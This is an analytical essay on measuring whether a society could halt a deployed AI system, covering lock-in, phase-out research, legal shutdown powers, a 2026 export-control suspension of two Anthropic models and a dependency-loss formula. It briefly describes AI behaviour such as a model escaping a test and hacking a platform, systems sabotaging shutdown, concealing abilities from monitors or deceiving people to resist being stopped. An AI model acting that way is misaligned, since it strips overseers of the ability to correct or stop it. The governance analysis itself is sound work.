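# Measuring whether a society could still decide to shut down an AI system

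## What it means for a society to be able to stop a technology

Governments have withdrawn technologies already in wide use, including pesticides, fuel additives, light bulbs and power stations. They usually did so on timetables of several years, and some of the decisions were later reversed. Whether a society could do the same with an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends partly on engineering and law, but also on the politics of who relies on the system, who understands it, who is paying attention and who can say no.

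When Sourbut, who writes about AI risk, visited the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, one of the main things the staff wanted to know was whether they could "just unplug it" if AI got too dangerous. Sourbut later wrote up the answer in the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, and also asked who the "we" would be and how they would agree to unplug it, but left these questions mostly open.

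A society needs three separate abilities to shut down an AI system. Somebody must have the technical means to switch it off, which includes access to the machines and a system that does not resist shutdown. Some public body must have the legal power to order the shutdown. The people who hold that power must also have the political capacity to reach the decision and stick to it despite opposition from those who would lose by it. A government can have the first two abilities and still lack the third. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority and physical access to a system but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, treats ownership and legal control as only part of what a state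 needs. It adds that evidence of a problem must reach someone with the authority to act on it while practical alternatives still exist.

### Halts and how they end

A halt is a public decision that stops the use of a deployed technology, either immediately or on a schedule. Halt capacity is a society's ability to decide on a halt, carry it out by a stated deadline and keep it in force. The unit to score is the halt attempt, which is one occasion when a body with some power tried to stop a technology. Each attempt has one of four outcomes.

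- Blocked: the attempt fails and use goes on.
- Temporary: use stops and later resumes.
- Partial: some uses end and others continue.
- Lasting: the use in question ends and does not come back.

The European Union halted sales of incandescent light bulbs for household use in stages, starting with 100-watt bulbs in 2009 and lowering the permitted wattage until September 2012 (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014, *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*). Lamps for medical and design purposes stayed legal. The halt therefore counts as lasting if its stated target was household lighting, but as partial if the target was every incandescent bulb. Judging whether a halt succeeded requires a precise statement of what was supposed to stop.

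The definition should include keeping a halt in force, because halts are sometimes reversed. Sweden adopted a nuclear phase-out and then reversed it, as Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) note in *From terminating to transforming*. They warn that a phase-out may never take hold without policies that bring on a replacement. Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Technologies in Decline* that decline is neither linear nor irreversible. They describe "zombie technology" that strong interests push back onto the market, with the revival of coal power as one example.

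### Lock-in and Collingridge's dilemma

Lock-in happens when past investment and adaptation make a technology hard to abandon. Firms build plants around it and train people to run them, customers change their habits, and each adjustment makes the next one more sensible. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called the result entrenchment and described one way it comes about in energy supply, which he named the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast demand generously and build to match. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to meet the forecast.

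*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can easily change it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent," Collingridge writes, "control has become costly and slow." His example was the car. In 1908, its design and the rules for its use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. Decades later, when the harms were plain, whole economies depended on driving.

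Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the dilemma as a formal argument. Either one tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, and fails because the predictions are unreliable, or one reacts to the consequences as they unfold, and fails because the technology has become rigid. Collingridge thought better prediction a lost cause and worked on the rigidity. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes society can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and he looked for signs that a technology would be inflexible. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list four:

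- a long lead time between decision and operation
- large units, so that each one is a big commitment
- heavy capital needs, which leave large sunk costs if the decision proves wrong
- dependence on specialised infrastructure

Collingridge found these signs in nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. The same features often make a technology cheap to run, which is why planners keep choosing it.

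AI fits the list only in part. Data centres are large and expensive and depend on special hardware, but a trained model is software. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a handful, and its operator can withdraw it far faster than a utility can retire a reactor. Inspecting only the data centres would miss much of the inflexibility, which probably lies in the routines, staffing and contracts that users have built around the system.

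Croy also raises an objection that applies to any attempt at measurement. Collingridge advises preferring technologies that are cheap to correct, but early on nobody can know what correction will cost. If air pollution from cars was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. This is a serious problem for someone choosing between new technologies, but much less of one for measuring halt capacity, which concerns technologies already in use, whose customers and suppliers an investigator can ask. Croy concedes as much in arguing that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

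### Four indicators

Four things seem most likely to decide whether a society with the legal power to order a halt could actually bring one about.

- Dependency depth is how much valued activity a society would lose, and for how long, if the system stopped. Every such loss lands on somebody, who then has a reason to fight the halt.
- Expertise concentration is the degree to which the people able to judge the system's risks work for, or take money from, those who profit from it. A government without independent advice has to rely on the maker's word or put off deciding.
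- Public salience is how much weight the public gives the issue against others, as distinct from what it thinks about it. A majority may favour a halt and never change a vote over it, which leaves officials with little to set against organised opposition.
- A veto coalition is a group of actors who together can prevent, delay or reverse a halt, and it matters most when it includes a veto player, meaning a person or body whose consent a policy change needs. A halt with broad support can still die in one committee or one court.

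The value of an indicator for one named halt, in one country, on one date, is a reading.

There appears to be no established index of halt capacity, and no single literature provides all four indicators. Veto players and salience are standard tools of political science, while the concern about dependence on AI comes from AI governance. Expertise concentration has a precedent in Collingridge, who thought that experts tend to serve the large organisations that commission them. Genus and Stirling also recount what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, the domination of a research field by a few experts. It is named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

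Much of the rest comes from research on phase-outs. Scholars of technology long preferred to study how new technologies arise, and a group of them turned to how societies get rid of old ones only in the past fifteen years or so. Stegmaier and colleagues wrote one of the field's founding texts and called its subject the governance of discontinuation. In the light-bulb case, they identify several tasks that proponents of a ban had to manage, including agreeing on what the problem was, keeping it on the political agenda and holding a coalition together. They add aftercare, the governing that continues after the exit, as with nuclear waste. Rinscheid and colleagues stress the resistance of incumbent firms and the availability of alternatives.

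Stegmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the light bulb was an easy case. The manufacturers' federation considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed, and citizens organised against the ban only after the EU had decided on it. Leaded gasoline, DDT, Concorde and German nuclear power are harder tests, because somebody powerful wanted to keep each of them in use.

Stegmaier and colleagues would have doubts about any indicators. They argue that a researcher should follow a discontinuation as it develops and let the relevant factors emerge, rather than start from a fixed list of variables. They have a point, because a fixed list loses the order of events, which can decide the outcome. But without a fixed list, nobody can compare cases or say anything about a halt that has not yet happened. Measuring the indicators more than once, and dating each measurement, recovers some of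 the order.

### The nearest existing measures for AI

Sourbut comes closest to a checklist, with six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

- rapidity: it gains power faster than anyone can react
- imperceptibility: nobody notices its growing power, or its harmful tendencies, until too late
- robustness: it has no single point of failure
- dependence: other valuable things rest on it, so removing it does collateral damage
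- defence: it can draw on protection, from weapons and hacking to public relations and the law
- expansionism: it copies itself or grows

Each property comes in degrees, and enough of any one can be sufficient. Most of them concern the technical means of stopping a system. Dependence is more directly political, because a shutdown would also destroy something that someone values and will act to keep. Sourbut expects dependence to become an obstacle first, as much through emotional attachment to AI companions as through economic reliance. The essay offers no way to measure any of the six properties.

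Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do propose measurements. Their argument is that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and participation, and that AI could remove the need a little at a time. To detect this they suggest tracking, among other things:

- AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital
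- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make
- the proportion of widely consumed culture that people rather than AI created
- the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it
- the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and the security services

These would show how much influence people retain over society as a whole, but not whether a particular government could withdraw a particular system by a given date. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open where the tipping points are.

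Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and resist, and a forecast that leaves this out will predict a smoother slide toward catastrophe than any real society would follow. If that is right, halt capacity can rise as well as fall, and a measure of dependence alone would capture only the fall. A recovery would show up in measures of salience and coalitions.

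The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) has the most developed indicators, in three groups: a society's vulnerability to harm from AI, its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt afterwards. These indicators measure resilience, or how well a country would withstand the damage, and a country could score well without being able to stop the AI causing it. Resilience is relevant to shutdown in one way, because switching off a system that people rely on is itself a shock.

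*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most direct treatment of whether governments are losing the ability to restrain AI development. It identifies 15 pathways by which they could lose it and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Kind of pathway | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
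| Hardware governance | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of limits on training | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of restrictions on research | None |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | Developing them; releasing them; releasing autonomous models | None | None |
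| Political feasibility | None | Societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes | AI company influence; states refusing verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

None of the five political pathways falls in the worst category, which is mildly encouraging, although the ratings are based on argument rather than a count of past cases. Barnett rates societal dependence as one of the harder pathways to undo and company influence as one of the easier, and also says that company influence makes the effects of dependence worse.

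Barnett also studies a different action, restraining the training of future models. The regime would ideally let people keep using existing models, partly to limit political opposition. A halt takes away something people are using, so a government might be able to restrain training but not carry out a halt.

Barnett also raises the strongest objection to measuring this, that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return". Before developers train a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do, and nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Governments may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it, so Barnett advises them to act early instead of waiting for a signal.

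The objection damages proposals that depend on locating a threshold. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) defines a "reversibility threshold", past which normal institutions can no longer rebuild lost human expertise, but leaves its location as a research question. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) derives a critical level of AI capability from a mathematical model, which predicts that a society that delegates a skill for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to get it back. Checking that figure would require observing societies that had crossed the threshold, and for advanced AI there are none.

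An estimate of what a shutdown would cost today and how long recovery would take is a smaller claim. For example, a hospital network that lost its AI scheduling system today might need six weeks to get appointments back to an acceptable level. The network can test this by turning the system off for a weekend and seeing what breaks. *The enrichment paradox* recommends such "fire drills" as a way to keep skills alive, and they provide a measurement whether or not the model behind the advice is correct. If the six weeks become ten a year later, the network can tell that a halt has become harder without knowing where any tipping point lies.

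This reply only partly answers Barnett. Ten weeks may be harmless or already too long, and we can't tell which from the reading. If dependence grows in jumps, a run of mild readings could come just before a bad one. Readings of cost and delay also rest on the assumption that an order to stop would shut down every copy of the system. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. For the largest open models, these come to about a terabyte, and Barnett calls verifying their deletion an unsolved problem. Once private parties hold copies, a government could score well on all four indicators and still have no way to stop the model.

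## Naming the halt and checking who has the power to order it

A government might be able to withdraw a chatbot released last week but not one its tax office has relied on for two years. Whether a country "could shut down AI" therefore depends on the system, the uses, the authority, the deadline and the duration, and the first step in measuring halt capacity is to write these down. The second is to check that a public body can lawfully give the order and that someone can carry it out, because the four indicators assume both.

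### Writing the halt down

A halt order can cover one named model, everything a company sells, or every model above some threshold. A threshold can leave out dangerous models. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover only systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at market prices, so an equally dangerous model that was cheaper to develop would keep running. The order can also stop all uses of a system or only some, such as use by foreigners or use in weapons. Each exemption spares someone a loss but gives the authorities another limit to enforce.

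The authority that orders the halt determines which law applies and how far the order reaches. If the French government wanted to stop an American model, it could try to keep the model off the French market, but it couldn't send inspectors to a data centre in Virginia. The deadline is the time between the order and when use must end. An office can train its staff on something else in six months but not in one afternoon. The halt may last for a fixed period, until the developer fixes a fault, or indefinitely. Without a stated duration, nobody can tell whether a halt ended as planned or its opponents overturned it.

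The answer depends a lot on these choices, as three example halts show. The new-model halt stops one model within days of its release. The government halt removes one company's model from a government that has built it into its daily work. The national halt stops all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) in a country.

| | New-model halt | Government halt | National halt |
|---|---|---|---|
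| System | One model, released this week | One company's model, in use for over a year | Every model above a set development cost |
| Uses | All customers | All work by government departments and their contractors | All public and commercial use in the country |
| Authority | A trade or security agency | The head of government, or the departments themselves | The legislature, or the executive under an emergency law |
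| Deadline | Same day | Six months | Thirty days |
| Duration | Until the agency is satisfied | Permanent | At least a year |
| Who loses most | The developer | Officials and contractors who work with the model | Most firms and households that use AI, and every developer |

The entries are illustrative, but two of the halts have real counterparts. The US government carried out a new-model halt in June 2026. The same year, the Pentagon set out to remove Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (Fredly, 2026) reports that a judge temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk on 26 March. No government appears to have tried a national halt.

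Changing one entry can turn a feasible halt into an impossible one. If the deadline for the government halt were cut from six months to one day, the law and the technology would be the same, but departments would have to go without the work the system does until they found a substitute. Officials who would only have complained about a six-month deadline would have good reason to refuse. If the new-model halt came a year after release instead of in the first week, the agency could still send the same letter to the company under the same law. But by then customers would have rewritten their software and retrained their staff around the model, and many would press their representatives to oppose the halt.

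A specification should also state what happens to the model after people stop using it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights. This gives investigators the evidence they need and makes a mistaken order easy to undo, but it also means that restarting the model may take little more than permission.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

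Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a US government directive under export control law. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

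The directive did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time who was foreign. It therefore disabled both models for all customers worldwide the same day and left its older models running.

The government's reason is known mainly from Anthropic, which objected to it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office the following month, instead attributes the order to the models' advanced hacking abilities.

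The two explanations imply halts of different lengths. A suspension over a jailbreak can end once the developer patches it. A suspension over the model's hacking ability might last until defenders catch up, or indefinitely, because that ability is part of what makes the model good at writing and repairing software. Removing it would take away much of what customers pay for.

Anthropic objected to the evidence and to the procedure. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with the company for thousands of hours to attack Fable's safeguards, and no one had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can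 make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the flaw trivial, and it based that judgement on its own review. Its complaint about procedure has outside support. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the order exposed the government's enormous power over frontier AI and the lack of a coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

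Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, so the suspension was a temporary halt by the definitions used here. It may also have been a failed halt, depending on what the government wanted, and Anthropic's account of the directive includes no end date or condition. The halt succeeded if officials wanted a pause while they looked into a jailbreak, but it failed if they wanted to keep a model with those hacking abilities out of foreign hands, because it lasted less than three weeks.

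Much of what makes a halt difficult was missing. Customers had been using older Claude models the week before and could go back to them the same evening. Hardly anyone could have signed a contract, dropped a supplier or reorganised a department around a product that was three days old. Few people can have come to depend on Fable by the Friday, since Anthropic's description of it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" counts everyone who could use it. Only one company had to act. It controlled access to the models and chose to comply at once, so the government never had to show how it would respond to a refusal.

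Halting a model becomes more disruptive as more businesses come to rely on it. Anthropic has announced partnerships to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services in 56 countries and to build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. An order to halt a model used this widely would cut off businesses that had no part in the dispute behind the order, many of them abroad.

### Who may order a halt

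Few governments have a law written for this purpose. By December 2026 the main powers, existing and proposed, were these:

| Power | Status | Who would give the order | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force, used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | A national security concern, with no published standard for AI models |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | A judgement that the step is necessary and appropriate |
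| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US House | Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident that has already occurred |
| California's plan | Recommendation to change state law | State officials | An emergency |

**US export controls.** In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as an escalation in the use of these controls. It also advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. If companies take that advice, it will weaken the government's power to halt an AI system through export controls. The June directive stopped American use only because Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from other users. A company that can separate them will respond to the next directive by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans.

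Export controls suit the other two example halts even less. They would do little to help a president remove a model from federal offices, where most users are American citizens, although the government could stop buying it. For a national halt, the Commerce Department could write to each American developer, but export law restricts what leaves the country and would not cover a foreign model that Americans had downloaded.

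**The AI Kill Switch Act.** Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026. It would oblige large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems and offer them to others. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these steps once a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of the following:

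- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

The company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Officials would inspect the company's systems to confirm the shutdown. These are strong terms for a halt with a same-day deadline, because they prevent the company from delaying it through an appeal, its best means of delay.

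The bill's fines may not be large enough to make a company obey an order. They would be up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company that earned more than that from its models could pay the maximum fine every day and still make money by staying open, at least until a court intervened. The bill would let the Secretary refer the matter to the Attorney General to seek a court order.

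Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events. The first is the Fable and Mythos suspension, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The second is an incident in July in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill's text fits neither event well. A jailbreak that had harmed nobody seems unlikely to count as a covered incident, so the Secretary probably could not have ordered the June suspension. The definition also excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this covers the July break-in because it began as a test, and the government could answer that the test ended when the model escaped. The bill authorises a response only to harm or loss of control, and only one company at a time. A government that wanted to stop a model before anything had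 gone wrong, or to stop all frontier models together, would need a different law.

**Other federal proposals.** When the bill appeared, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI. In September the Republican senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats, and the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft from other negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In an executive order of 2 June, the White House asked companies to voluntarily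 give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on the website of Lieu's office. Early access may help officials identify a worrying model, but it does not give them a way to withdraw it.

**California** matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) advertised it as advancing "an AI kill switch". The order told a state agency to gather experts, who had two months to recommend changes to state law, including a shutdown mechanism that an independent organisation would keep testing. It created no power to shut anything down. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, traces the idea of a shutdown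 mechanism to a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Recommendations published on 18 November would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that the plan provides for several layers of intervention rather than one switch. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

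Reporting deadlines limit how fast any halt can begin, because officials can't order a stop to something they haven't heard about. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report. The California plan has a shorter deadline and a looser trigger. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes it as covering any system that state officials deem dangerous. But the plan is still a set of recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Even if the legislature adopts it, Congress could override it with a law like the Senate draft.

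**The European Union and the United Kingdom.** The EU has the clearest power in force. Under Article 93 of its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026. Before making a request, it may open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. This procedure seems more likely to end in a partial halt than in a same-day shutdown.

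The Commission's power covers only the EU market, so a model it recalled could keep running elsewhere. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could pursue a model in civilian use but could not use the Act to remove one from an army. In Britain, where Foreign Office staff asked Sourbut about unplugging AI, the government has refused to create a shutdown power.

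These laws and bills give the decision to very different people, and nobody has settled who should make it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers asking for kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who can use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies all three, but it gives the decision to one cabinet secretary, who must consult two other officials serving the same president, and a judge becomes involved only afterwards. This allows a fast halt, but the speed would be just as useful to an administration with a grudge against a company. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect companies better but would probably rule out a same-day halt. This trade-off is hard to avoid in a specification that names both an authority and a deadline.

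### Who can carry it out

An order also has to reach somebody who controls the right equipment. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that a shutdown can act on the hardware, the network or the software, and that each level has its own "intervention owner", who may not be the company that built the model. At any level the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can switch off one chip or the whole building. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. Stopping an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, may take several interventions at once if it has escaped from where it was supposed to run.

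The level at which a halt is applied affects how much it disrupts and who opposes it. Turning off a data centre to stop one model also stops every other service in the building, so the owners of those services will oppose the halt too. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that would work, then find out who owns it and how to contact them. Officials could list most of these interventions, owners and contacts before an emergency, and it is easy to check whether they have.

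Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and three co-authors examined the bluntest option, cutting the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do it both quickly and lawfully. They place it last on a ladder of six responses:

| Response | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
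|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
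| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | There are many separate connections, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup generators keep the facility running, or the system is using computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The right building may also be hard to find, because the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the ones that could have trained it. If a company won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown and the grid as a weak backstop. A system might also resist shutdown, for instance by deceiving the people who would order it.

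This finding does not cover civilisational emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues deliberately exclude those cases, and they do not examine controls on the model itself. The June suspension needed no power cut because Anthropic turned the models off. Cutting the power becomes important when the developer refuses or is unable to act.

Colgan and colleagues' main scenario shows how a developer could be unable to stop a system built on its own model. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The original developer has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should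 decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. That is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a working off switch and inspections. But the bill would probably miss this case. The firm running the agent would be unlikely to earn $500 million a year from it, and the developer, which might well be covered, would be unable to shut it down. The Secretary could close the gap by rewriting the definition of a covered company, but this would help only if done before the incident.

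### The three halts in the United States

In December 2026 the US government could order a new-model halt and have it carried out, provided that the developer is American, runs the model itself and cooperates. This power worked in June, but it comes from export law, which was written for other purposes, and it may shrink as companies learn to check nationality.

The legal authority for the government halt is less clear. An administration can tell its own departments to stop using a product, but a court may block some of the measures it takes against the supplier, as one did in March. The practical difficulty is finding every copy. Contractors may have built the model into software that they sell to the government under another name, and copies may run on government machines that the developer can't reach. Somebody would need to list where the model is in use before setting a deadline.

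The national halt fails this check because no US statute provides for it, and the closest bill would cover only one company and one incident at a time. Officials could try a series of export directives, but each could be challenged, and officials still couldn't recall open models that people had already downloaded.

An investigator should record the missing statute and the downloaded copies as separate kinds of failure, because Congress could fix only the first. Legislation can't recall the copies, so the specification has to be narrowed, perhaps to models that companies run for their customers. Congress could pass the missing statute, so its absence is partly a political matter that the four indicators can help explain. The time needed to pass it then counts against the deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill in December, after more than four months before Congress, so a national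 halt with a thirty-day deadline would require Congress to move far faster than it has so far.

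## Measuring how deeply people and institutions depend on the system

Most figures on AI adoption count users. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. This measures how many firms use AI at all, so a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its payroll on AI.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Everyone on that team uses AI, but they would probably hand in much the same documents without it. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. Both would count as users in a survey, but the second would lose far more without AI.

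Some surveys come closer to measuring how deeply firms depend on AI. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 75% were using AI. The firms rated 62% of those uses as having low importance to the business and only 16% as having high importance. Both adoption and importance have probably risen since, but the results show that adoption can be a poor measure of importance.

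### From a list of activities to a number

An investigator can estimate dependency depth in four steps.

1. List the activities that use the system, described as jobs that the people doing them would recognise, such as "checking benefit claims".
2. Give each activity a weight for how much it matters, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Estimate what share of each activity people could restore without the system after a set time. A share of 1 means the activity is back to its level before the halt.
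4. Trace which further activities rely on the ones listed, and add them even if they use no AI themselves.

The loss at time T is then the sum, over all activities, of the weight times the share not yet restored:

L(T) = Σ wᵢ × (1 − rᵢ(T))

Here wᵢ is the weight of activity i, and rᵢ(T) is the share of that activity restored by time T. The loss ranges from 0, when every activity on the list is back to normal, to 1, when all of them have stopped.

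Take an invented benefits office that uses one model for three jobs and has to give it up.

| Activity | Weight | Restored after 7 days | Loss after 7 days | Restored after 90 days | Loss after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering letters | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Checking claims | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Detecting fraud | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.36 | | 0.07 |

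After a week the value of this work to the office is down 36%, and after 90 days it is down 7%. Fraud detection has the smallest weight but causes the largest part of the loss, because hardly anyone in the office can still do it by hand. Counting users would have made it seem that the office depended on the system most for letters.

The same table gives the substitution time once the office decides what level is acceptable. If that level is 90% of normal, the substitution time is at most a week for the letters, at most 90 days for the claims, and more than 90 days for fraud detection. A halt with a seven-day deadline would therefore leave claims and fraud detection below the acceptable level when it took effect.

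The weights are a judgement, and people will disagree about them. Officials might weight by budget, while claimants would care most about being paid. With equal weights, the office's loss would be 0.47 after a week and 0.10 after 90 days. It is better to report the range of results than to argue for one set of weights. It is also better to report the worst-hit activity separately, because an average can hide the loss of a small but essential activity. For example, an ambulance service might still be able to do 95% of its work but be unable to dispatch ambulances.

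The fourth step is the easiest to skip. Suppose the office also pays claimants, using ordinary software, but can pay only the claims that staff have checked. Payments then fall to half after a week, even though the payment process doesn't use AI. If payments get a weight of 0.4 and the other three jobs are cut to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss after a week rises from 0.36 to 0.41. The investigator must avoid counting the same harm twice. If claims are worth checking only because people then get paid, most of the weight should go to the payments.

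What counts as a substitute depends on how much the halt covers. An office that loses one new model can go back to last month's version. If it loses everything one company makes, it can buy from a competitor. If every frontier model in the country stops, it has only its own staff and older software. The same job can therefore have a different restored share in each case, and a measurement is nearly meaningless without a list of the substitutes that the halt would leave available.

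### Outages, bans and retired models

Outages are the easiest source of restored shares, since they stop a system without anyone having to order it. But most last only hours, which is long enough to show who notices but not whether anyone could manage for a month. People can put work off until the evening, so a brief outage may cause almost no loss even for a user who would be helpless after a week.

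An outage can also reveal substitutes that fail together. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, so a firm that had named one as its backup for the other could not rely on either that morning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that when institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures become correlated.

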